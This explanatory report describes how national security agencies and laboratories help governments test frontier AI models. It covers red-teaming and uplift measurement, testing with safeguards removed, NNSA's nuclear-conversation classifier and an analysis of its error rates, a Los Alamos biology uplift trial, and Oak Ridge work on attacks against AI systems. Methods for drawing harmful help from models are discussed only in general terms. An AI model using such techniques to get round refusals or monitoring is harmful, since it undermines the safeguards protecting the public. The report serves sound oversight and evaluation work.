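# How national security agencies supply governments with the capacity to test AI

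## What testing an AI model for a government requires

Several governments now test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to find out whether they could help someone build a weapon, break into a computer network or cause other serious harm. Britain and the United States have each set up a small civilian body to do this. Both bodies rely on much older institutions, including nuclear weapons laboratories, signals intelligence agencies, military test offices and cybersecurity agencies. These institutions give civilian testers help they could hardly get elsewhere, but also bring their own secrecy and priorities.

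### Evaluations, red-teaming and uplift

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding document, defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a system's "safety-relevant properties". It states that they are not pass/fail tests and do not set conditions for release. The institute is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for release decisions. Its testers produce information, and a company or a minister decides what to do with it.

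In a simple test of cyber capability, testers might build a small network cut off from the outside world, leave a known weakness in one machine and hide a file behind it. They give the model a command line and tell it to fetch the file. Because results can vary between attempts, they repeat the test many times and record how often the model gets the file and how far it gets when it fails. Then they move on to a harder network. With enough of these tasks, they can rank models. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, found that two recent Chinese open-weight models (models anyone can download and run), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

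Red-teaming is a looser method in which experts try to draw harmful output or behaviour from a system in any way they can think of, so the result depends a good deal on their skill and patience. A chemist who knows where a synthesis usually goes wrong will question the system about that step, where someone without the training would accept a fluent answer.

In both kinds of test, testers often want to measure uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with the other tools that person could use. For example, in 2023 the UK government included the ability to "meaningfully lower barriers for a human attacker" in its list of capabilities to look for. A model that recites a textbook gives little uplift, because the person could read the textbook instead. The most direct way to measure uplift is to set two groups of people the same task, give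 only one group the model, and compare the results. Such trials are slow and expensive, so testers often use question sets instead and compare the model's scores with those of human experts.

Testers usually want the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what a released model will do. If a tester asks a fully guarded model for help with a nerve agent and gets a refusal, the tester has learned that the refusal works on that wording. Whether the model could have given useful help is still unknown, and it matters, because people find ways round refusals and thieves might steal the model outright. The UK government was blunt about this in 2023: the safeguards of the time could not stop a determined person from misusing a model. Testing the safeguards themselves is a separate job, for which they have to be switched on. Developers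 seem to accept the logic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release of May 2026, they "frequently" supply the American testing centre with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the US Commerce Department that houses the centre.)

### Knowledge of the threat, and why it is secret

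To test an AI model for risks involving weapons or serious cyber attacks, a government needs knowledge of the threat, staff cleared to handle that knowledge, secure places to work, computing power, and access to the model, with most of the difficulty stemming from the knowledge.

To judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon, the tester has to know at which steps attempts fail. Published accounts tend to leave those steps out or get them wrong. The people who know them are weapons designers, scientists in defensive programmes and intelligence analysts who follow what particular states and groups have attempted. Governments gathered these people into a few institutions decades ago and made their knowledge secret. Science ministries and standards agencies such as NIST never had a reason to hold that knowledge, so the American centre set up TRAINS, a taskforce through which security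 agencies take part in its testing.

Security agencies have the most control over testing expertise in the field of nuclear weapons. In biology and cybersecurity, a civilian institute can hire much of the expertise it needs, because biology is mostly a civilian science and private companies employ many people whose job is breaking into networks. Hiring them does not give the institute an intelligence service's knowledge of a particular adversary.

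Classification is a government's system for marking information as secret and limiting who may see it. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 set out three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much damage disclosure could do to national security. Britain's levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret. A security clearance is official permission to see information up to a given level. A government grants it after vetting the person, which includes checking their finances, criminal record and foreign contacts. The holder must also need the particular information for their job.

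American law puts nuclear secrets in their own category, Restricted Data. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists until the government releases it, whereas other information becomes secret only when an official decides it needs protection. The Department of Energy issues its own clearances for Restricted Data, known as Q and L, and a Top Secret clearance from another department does not automatically give access to it.

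It is unsettled how far the "born secret" doctrine applies beyond government employees. In 1979 the US government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together from unclassified material. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the doctrine. The same question arises in testing AI models. If a model worked out a correct design detail from public physics, then on the government's reading of the Act it might show Restricted Data to a tester who has no clearance.

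Test questions can be as sensitive as their answers. If a weapons scientist writes fifty questions to find out whether a model understands the hard parts of a design, anyone who reads them learns which parts the scientist's government thinks are hard, which is much of what a would-be builder wants to know. Marking also gives information away, since telling a company that its model got a question right confirms the answer. A cyber security test built on a software flaw that is not publicly known shows that an agency has found the flaw, and may hint at how it plans to use it. Executive Order 13526 let officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something the separate facts do not. Thresholds can also be secret, and the US government classifies the level of cyber capability above which a model falls under its June 2026 order.

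### People, rooms, computers and the model

Once the questions are secret, the people who write, ask and mark them need clearances. Security agencies already employ cleared specialists. A new civilian institute has to wait for vetting, which can take many months. In the United States a clearance normally requires citizenship, and many AI researchers come from other countries. The British institute also planned to borrow staff, and in 2023 the UK government thanked companies and civil society organisations for their interest in seconding people to it. Secondment is a quick way to get machine-learning skill, but a person on a short loan from a private company is an awkward candidate for deep vetting.

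The work then needs a secure facility, a building or room with controlled entry whose computers have no connection to the public internet. Weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies already have these for their ordinary work, but a civilian body must build and accredit its own or use another organisation's. The current published duties of the American centre, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), reflect this. It leads "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, and coordinates with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies on methods and tests. However, its agreements with developers also provide for testing in classified environments.

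Testing also takes computing power. A cyber exercise may run for hours, and testers may need hundreds of runs. Some tests involve training the model further to see what a determined misuser could get out of it. For unclassified work, testers can often send their questions to the developer's servers. Secret questions cannot pass through the company's systems, so the chips and a copy of the model have to be inside the secure facility.

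America's weapons laboratories have large secure computers because they simulate warheads, a task that grew after the country stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. But computing power is the easiest of the five inputs for a civilian body to get without the laboratories. The UK government promised its institute priority access to the national AI Research Resource, which was to include Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at Bristol University. That works well for the open part of the work, but secret question sets should not be run on a university machine.

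The model is the one input that security agencies also lack. It belongs to the developer, and governments normally get access by agreement. In Britain, leading companies promised the Frontier AI Taskforce priority access to their systems, and the government said it would seek the same for the institute that replaced the taskforce. The American centre works through what NIST calls "voluntary agreements". In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release. NIST said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

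A government can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation, because anyone can download them. The American centre has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The developer of a closed model can refuse access if it dislikes the terms, but security agencies have some influence over that decision. A company may well prefer to give an unreleased model without safeguards to an organisation experienced in preventing leaks, and only such an organisation can tell the company what information its model contains about secret subjects.

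### The claim that only governments can do it

In the British institute's founding document, the UK government argued that AI developers' own safety research follows no common standard and that outsiders cannot verify the results. It added that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security", because these evaluations require access to very sensitive knowledge. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had made the same claim about governments' role shortly before in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), where he also complained that AI companies were "marking their own homework".

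The objection to AI companies testing their own models supports testing by any competent outsider, including a university or a private auditor. The argument from secrecy applies only to tests that need secret knowledge, and a good deal of useful testing in cyber security and biology does not. Even for tests that do, it is slightly too strong to say that only governments can run them. Defence contractors already employ cleared staff and handle classified material, so a private tester could do the same if a government gave it permission.

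A further gap in the argument, more important in practice, is that only some parts of a government have access to its secrets. An official in a science ministry who has no clearance has no more access to secret weapons knowledge than an engineer at an AI company. The UK government allowed for this in one sentence of the same document, saying that the institute would draw on the "specialist expertise of the defence and national security community" to assess national security risks. The quality of a civilian institute's tests of these risks is therefore limited by its arrangements with the agencies that hold the knowledge.

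### Institutions and their names, 2023 to 2026

Both governments have renamed or moved their testing bodies more than once.

- **April 2023.** The British government announces the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million.
- **October and November 2023.** President Biden signs an executive order on AI, to which MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* traces the creation of the US AI Safety Institute that year. In Britain the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.
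- **November 2024.** The American institute forms the taskforce described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, whose full name is Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS.
- **February 2025.** Britain renames its body the AI Security Institute. The initials, AISI, stay the same.
- **June 2025.** Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renames the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remains within NIST.
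- **July 2026.** A new British government breaks up the science department and, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), moves the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government.
- **September and October 2026.** President Trump orders federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, as TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* reported. By 12 October the American centre appears in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* under its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
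- **November 2026.** CAISSI has no permanent director, and the head of NIST is standing in, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). At the end of the month Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offers AI companies independent evaluation by the AI Security Institute and, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, opens its expertise to other countries.

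## Nuclear weapons laboratories and the Department of Energy

The US Department of Energy owns the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, which hold the knowledge that civilian AI testers find hardest to get. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear parts of the warheads, and Sandia, also in New Mexico, designs most of the other parts. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the department, oversees all three laboratories, although contractors run them from day to day. Scientists in NNSA's counterterrorism and counterproliferation office study how a terrorist group or a new nuclear state might build a device, which is closely related to the question of whether an AI model could help someone build one.

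According to *AI*, an undated page on the Department of Energy's website, the department, through NNSA, leads the US government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) For chemical, biological and other threats, the department says its role is only to coordinate assessments across the government. It also takes part in TRAINS, the interagency taskforce on model testing.

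### Testing Claude in a top secret cloud

In April 2024 NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic, to find out whether someone could use it to help develop a weapon. Anthropic announced the work that November through Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The pilot was to run until February 2025 so that NNSA could also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. Both models were already on sale when NNSA tested them, so this was post-deployment testing, and a bad result would have meant changing a product that people were using.

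NNSA's questions could not pass through Anthropic's own systems, so the company worked with its partner Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, to prepare Claude for government use in a top secret environment. Anthropic believed no frontier model had run in one before. A month before the announcement, President Biden had directed the Energy Department and other agencies in a memorandum to test AI in classified settings.

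In this kind of red-teaming, an expert typically starts with questions whose answers they know and presses further wherever the model gives a correct answer that is not in textbooks. Anthropic did not disclose what NNSA found because the testing was so sensitive, and the public still cannot tell whether months of testing turned up anything alarming in the two models' answers. Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

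### Turning secret knowledge into a filter

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that, after a year of red-teaming, it and NNSA began to work on countermeasures. NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons development from an ordinary one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Matthew Gault (2025), in WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, reported that the list was controlled but not classified. The government limits who may have a controlled document, but readers do not need a security clearance.

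An indicator can be much less sensitive than the knowledge behind it. A weapons scientist might know that people designing weapons have to ask about two subjects together, while people studying reactors almost never do. The scientist can tell a company to watch for the combination without explaining what it is for. Even so, readers could infer from the list of indicators what worries its writers, as they could from test questions, which is presumably why NNSA keeps the list controlled.

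Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts text much like an email spam filter but looks for conversations about building nuclear weapons. To test it, the company generated concerning and harmless prompts based on examples from NNSA. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked whether it had labelled them correctly. The company then adjusted its approach based on their comments and repeated the process.

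Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. In one case, it reported, the classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts that members of its own red team had sent during routine tests without knowing the classifier was running. That is a fair check that the system works in practice, but the red team's prompts were probably more like the prompts used to test the classifier than the questions of a careful proliferator, who would have good reason to sound like a student.

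In use, the classifier also wrongly flagged conversations that were only about the news when events in the Middle East, most likely the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, drew attention to nuclear weapons. Anthropic corrected these errors with a further step it calls hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together for more context.

### Why neither side could do it alone

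NNSA could not share its classified knowledge with Anthropic. Anthropic had the model, the engineers and the users' conversations, but it had to protect users' privacy. According to Anthropic, combining what each side had under these restrictions was harder than the technical work. With the synthetic prompts, NNSA could check the classifier's labels without reading customers' messages, and Anthropic could test the classifier without seeing classified material.

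The company could have built a filter from public sources that caught crude requests, but its engineers would have had to guess which technical questions mattered. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) describes the same difficulty for AI developers generally. (The forum is an industry body that Anthropic founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others.) Without realistic information about threats, a developer struggles to work out how harm might happen, design a good test or decide what score should cause alarm. Hiring a former weapons designer would be of limited help, because the designer would still have to keep classified information secret.

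NNSA could have tested a copy of the model without the company's engineers, but it could not have installed a filter on Claude and had no authority to read the traffic. Finding out that a model is dangerous is of limited use to an agency that cannot change the model or the service around it.

The arrangement also relies heavily on trust. Only NNSA can judge whether the list of indicators covers the right subjects, and only Anthropic sees how the classifier behaves with real users, so a university researcher can check neither. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. If several did, NNSA could at least compare how the same indicators perform at different companies.

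### The published accuracy figures

In the test on synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries, missed the other 5.2%, and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, which Anthropic rounded to 96%, and the company called the testing preliminary. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described the 5.2% as harmless conversations marked as harmful, an error Axios later corrected.

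Anthropic did not publish how many of the prompts were harmless, but its error rates imply that about 73% were harmful. The classifier's only errors were harmful prompts it missed, which made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones. If there were 300 prompts, roughly 220 were harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier missed 11 or 12.

The accuracy figure is a nearly useless guide to performance on real traffic, because almost three-quarters of the test prompts were about weapons and the share among real conversations must be tiny. A program that flagged every prompt would have scored 73% on the test. With real users, a program could be almost perfectly accurate without ever flagging anything.

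The detection rate carries over somewhat better. With about 220 harmful prompts, random variation alone could put the rate anywhere from roughly 91% to 97%, compared with the published 94.8%. But the developers were refining the classifier with NNSA's comments on prompts of this kind, and classifiers tend to score better on material that guided their design. Both figures also depend on how closely the prompts match what real people write. Anthropic acknowledged that its synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, and that real traffic was more complex.

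### What happens when almost every conversation is innocent

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 conversation in 100,000 is concerning, and that the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In 10 million conversations, 100 would be concerning and the classifier would catch 95 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 innocent conversations, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct.

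The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate (the share of conversations that are concerning), d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. When b is very small, the result depends mostly on how f compares with b. Raising detection from 95% to 100% would barely change the share of flags that are correct, which would still be about 1%. Cutting false alarms makes a large difference, as the table shows for the same 10 million conversations.

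| False alarm rate | Innocent conversations flagged | Concerning conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 95 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

The published test found no false alarms, but it used too few harmless prompts to show that the classifier's false alarm rate is as low as the one at the bottom of this table. If the actual rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent harmless prompts is (1 − f)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of f that brings this chance down to 5%, which is about 3/n. They call this the rule of three.

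For 80 harmless prompts, the rule gives 3/80, or just under 4%. The test is therefore compatible with any false alarm rate from zero to about 3.7%. At 3.7%, the 10 million conversations would produce about 370,000 false flags, and only about 1 flag in 3,900 would be right. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need 3,000 harmless prompts without an error, and to show that it is below 0.001%, it would need 300,000. Synthetic prompts are cheap enough to generate in that quantity, but an expert at NNSA could not check the labels on so many.

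Even a test with 300,000 prompts would be accurate only if the prompts resembled real conversations. Otherwise, it could miss a burst of false alarms like the one that followed the news from the Middle East, when many innocent people started asking about the same subject in the same week. A classifier with a low average false alarm rate can still overwhelm its reviewers when they most want it to work.

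The classifier can still be useful, because a flag need only prompt a closer look, which Anthropic's additional review step provides. Suppose this step keeps all 95 correct flags and wrongly passes 1 in 100 of the 10,000 false ones. About 100 false flags would remain, so nearly half of all the flags left would be correct. In practice the gain is likely to be smaller, because two automated steps that read the same text may make the same mistakes. Company staff can then review the remaining flags, but without clearances they have only NNSA's indicators to go by. In hard cases they would want a weapons scientist's opinion, which would require sharing a customer's conversation.

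### Whether the effort addresses a real danger

Some experts doubt that the classifier protects against much. One is Heidy Khlaif, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. Khlaif, who has a background in nuclear safety, argued in Gault's WIRED article that a model can reveal only what it has learned. If Claude's training data contained no sensitive nuclear material, then NNSA's failure to draw any out would be little evidence that its questions were thorough, and that result would be a weak basis for a filter. She also objected to unregulated companies gaining access to sensitive national security information.

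Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, was more sympathetic. He told WIRED that most current models did not worry him much, but that the concerns deserved to be taken seriously because nobody knows what models will be able to do in five years. He wanted Anthropic to explain in more detail which risk it had in mind. Anthropic replied that much of its safety work, including the classifier, prepares for future risks.

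Khlaif's argument is strong against anyone who cites the testing as proof that Claude is safe, but weaker against the classifier itself. A model trained on a great deal of public physics might connect facts that no single source connects, and this ability should grow as models improve. NNSA's experts are better placed than anyone to notice if a model does this. But because the red-teaming results are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier addresses a problem that NNSA found or one that it fears.

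In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, where nuclear security experts discussed threats to civilian materials and facilities. The forum concluded that a malicious actor's main obstacle is getting high-quality nuclear material, not hazardous knowledge. A chatbot cannot supply this material. The most sensitive category starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20%.

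If that is right, testers should spend more effort on whether a model could help someone steal material or sabotage a plant. The experts said a model could piece together a facility's layout and weak points from scattered public documents, plan a way past several layers of security, or write convincing messages to trick the staff. The forum noted that the nuclear industry has long published a good deal about its operations, which was less risky when an outsider had to request each document and read it by hand. These abilities largely concern cybersecurity and infrastructure protection in general, and testers can study many of them without weapons secrets.

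The forum deliberately excluded weapons design from its workshops, partly because classification makes it so hard to discuss, so its conclusion is not a judgment of NNSA's work. A terrorist group needs material above all. Help with design would matter more to a state with enrichment plants, which may already have the material but lack design experience. States also have their own physicists and could run an open-weight model on their own machines, where Anthropic's filter would not screen their questions.

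### The government's break with Anthropic

In February 2026 a political dispute threatened the partnership. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and President Trump responded by ordering every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon (order reprinted in Fortune, 2026). At the time, Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 people, and at Lawrence Berkeley, another of the department's laboratories, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

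*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports an NNSA spokesperson's statement that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. A laboratory that writes code with Claude is plainly using that technology, but an agency that questions Claude to find out whether it is dangerous needs access for a different reason. If officials read the order to cover both, they will lose the ability to test a leading model because of a dispute unrelated to nuclear weapons. Anthropic can keep the classifier going without the government because it runs on the company's systems, but the indicators will gradually go out of date without NNSA's help.

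### Biology tests at Los Alamos

In biology, the laboratories have less exclusive knowledge, and they mostly offer testers laboratory space, equipment and experienced staff. In July 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced a study with Los Alamos on how well its models could help people with practical laboratory work. OpenAI's earlier tests had used written questions, and it pointed out that describing a technique is much easier than performing it on a real sample. The plan was to give GPT-4o, including its voice and vision features, to novices and experts and measure the uplift for each group.

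The Los Alamos study was smaller and tested a different model. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five to use only the internet. Everyone had about three days to put a piece of DNA into harmless *E. coli* bacteria so that the bacteria would make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The task was a safe stand-in for procedures that a malicious person might need.

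| Outcome | ChatGPT o1 and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Proinsulin confirmed by mass spectrometry | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

These differences are too small to show that the model helped. If o1 had made no difference, the AI group would still have come out at least this far ahead by chance about a quarter of the time on the first attempt and half the time on two attempts. The researchers acknowledged that they had too few participants for statistical significance and wrote only that the results were "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring". The laboratory's publicity was less careful. In July 2025, five months before the paper, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) stated that the findings show ways AI can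 improve novices' skills for both good and harmful purposes.

The researchers acknowledged weaknesses in the design. The task was too easy, since most of the internet-only group eventually finished it, which left little room for a model to show any benefit. An expert also stepped in when participants got stuck, which makes it less clear what each group achieved on its own. For future studies, the researchers suggested making the task harder with time limits, missing reagents or mislabelled samples, and dividing it into independent stages so that someone who fails on the first day can still attempt the second.

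Some of the most useful findings came from watching volunteers work. In early trials they used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which they found distracting and which repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this problem, although some participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. The researchers suggested that a developer could limit harm by having its model refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment, though this would also frustrate many honest students.

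Time is the more serious obstacle for a government that wants to test every important model. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimated that designing such a trial, getting approval for human-subjects research, running it and interpreting the results can take weeks or months. When their paper appeared in December 2025, OpenAI had already replaced o1 with newer models. They recommended running one or a few large trials to find exactly where a model helps, then turning those points into a set of questions, images and recordings that testers can put to each new model cheaply. Los Alamos paid for the pilot from its own research budget, and OpenAI supplied access to the models. The work contained no secrets, so the public can examine it in a way it cannot examine NNSA's testing of Claude.

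### AI security research at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee belongs to the Energy Department but does not design nuclear weapons. Its Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research studies how attackers can fool or break AI systems and how to make those systems more resistant, according to the laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. A typical problem in this field is an image classifier that stops recognising a vehicle because someone has stuck a patch on it. NNSA, by contrast, wanted to know whether a working model would help an attacker do harm.

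Testing AI models for nuclear risks overlaps with testing their security, because a prompt that gets past a model's refusals is also a kind of attack on the model. Jamison (2026), in *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale*, reported in March that Oak Ridge National Laboratory had introduced Photon, a framework for quickly finding weaknesses in AI models on exascale machines, which perform at least a billion billion calculations a second. Automated searching suits this work because a program can often check whether an attack has worked, but it suits nuclear questions much less well because someone with the right knowledge has to judge each answer.

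### Computing power for science and for testing

The Energy Department has some of the world's largest supercomputers, and its new AI projects are larger still, but nearly all of that capacity is for science and weapons work. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, said at a 2026 conference that his agency had been the leading customer for high-performance computing for 30 years. Private investment in AI, however, far exceeds the government's. "The U.S. government can no longer set the pace," he said, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. He added that his agency could not keep up if it still took five to seven years to buy equipment.

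The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud, built with AWS, that can hold Restricted Data classified as Secret. An NNSA spokesperson told FedScoop that it was the first cloud with agency-wide approval for such data. According to MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data*, the cloud will connect NNSA's laboratories, plants and production sites, give them shared tools for design, simulation and data analysis, and run NNSA's first Genesis projects. MeriTalk did not list testing other companies' AI models among the cloud's purposes.

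Other deals follow the same pattern. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for use by national laboratory scientists. The Decoder listed the intended uses as medicine, energy, cybersecurity, basic physics and the laboratories' nuclear security programme. Congress gave the department $150 million through 2026 for AI models that the laboratories would build with industry, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. This money pays for making and using models, not for evaluating them, though it might make laboratory staff better testers by giving them more practice with frontier systems.

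The chip shortage matters less for testing a model on nuclear questions than one might conclude from these sums. A laboratory needs only enough specialised chips to run one copy of the model, a small fraction of what it took to train it. For most nuclear questions, it is harder to get the developer's permission to put the model inside a classified system, official approval for the system to hold the questions, and time from scientists whose main job is working on warheads.

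The new cloud could help with the approval. A Top Secret environment like the one that held Claude in 2024 does not automatically have permission to hold Restricted Data. A cloud with that permission could hold both the most sensitive questions and a developer's model, if NNSA allots some of it to testing and the developer agrees.

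## How the US civilian testing centre draws on other agencies

NNSA and the other agencies with secrets to test against can question a closed model only after its developer has handed it over. Since 2024 the government's main contact with developers has been a small centre in the Commerce Department, now called CAISSI, with a budget of $10 million a year. Its staff can run many unclassified tests alone, but they borrow people, questions and secure computers from other agencies for tests that need secret knowledge.

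### The TRAINS taskforce

The centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, set up TRAINS on 20 November 2024 and chairs it. According to NIST, the first members from the Defense Department included NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the military's use of data and AI. The Energy Department joined with ten of its national laboratories. The Department of Homeland Security also joined, including its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, was the other founding member. By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies, though NIST did not name the new ones.

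The taskforce covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure such as power grids, and conventional military capabilities. Most of its member agencies have expertise in these areas. The NSA knows how states break into networks, for example, and Homeland Security tracks how terrorists might use chemicals and germs. NIH scientists mostly do open research, but they can tell a tester whether a model's advice would work in an ordinary laboratory.

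### Help before, during and after a test

Before the centre's testers can judge whether a developer's unreleased model could help someone produce a dangerous virus, they need to know where past attempts have failed. In a national security memorandum issued a month before TRAINS began, President Biden told Homeland Security to supply this kind of threat information and asked it to advise on whether proposed classified tests in biology and chemistry were feasible (White House, 2024).

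Biden gave the centre and the Energy and Homeland Security departments 210 days to draw up a plan for such tests. The plan was to include ways to keep anyone from mistaking a test for work on an offensive weapon. If a government scientist gets a model to improve a pathogen, even just to see whether it can, a foreign government could take that for a breach of the treaty banning biological weapons.

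Evaluators from other agencies may take part in the test, according to NIST, so a government virologist could follow up on a suspicious answer that an engineer would have let pass. For secret questions, Biden told NNSA to prepare the technical and legal means to move models, including company-owned ones, quickly into its own facilities. Once NNSA had a model at the right classification level, it was to finish a first evaluation within 30 days, testing the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training on selected material that might bring out more ability.

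After the test, Homeland Security was to help interpret the biology and chemistry results. Biden also told every agency that tested AI systems to share its results with the centre within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If a model could significantly harm public safety, the centre was to tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk.

Information is most likely to get lost at this last step, when the centre tells the company what it found. The centre's engineers may learn from a cleared colleague that a model's answer is alarming but not be allowed to tell the company why. They can write something less sensitive than the finding, as NNSA did for Anthropic, but that takes time, and the company may be days from releasing the model.

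### What the developers agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, giving the centre access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the centre and its British counterpart published the results of joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. CAISI, as the centre was then called, said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements cover testing before release, often on versions with reduced safeguards, as well as further assessment after release and joint research. The developers decide what to change in response to the findings.

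The status of classified testing is less clear. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the companies' models "will be tested in classified environments". NIST said only that the agreements support such testing. It also said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but not how many were classified, so most of them could have been unclassified.

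Industry groups welcomed the deal. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was the right agency for this work and that the federal government should lead it. Companies have reason to prefer one federal tester to several agencies or fifty states. The White House may have been less pleased. It was drafting its own order on AI at the time, and CAISI had to take the announcement down soon after posting it, according to one unnamed person quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

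### Two evaluations of DeepSeek models

CAISI's most detailed published results are on Chinese open-weight models, which it can download without asking anyone. Its first large study, released in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), including public ones and private ones that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies.

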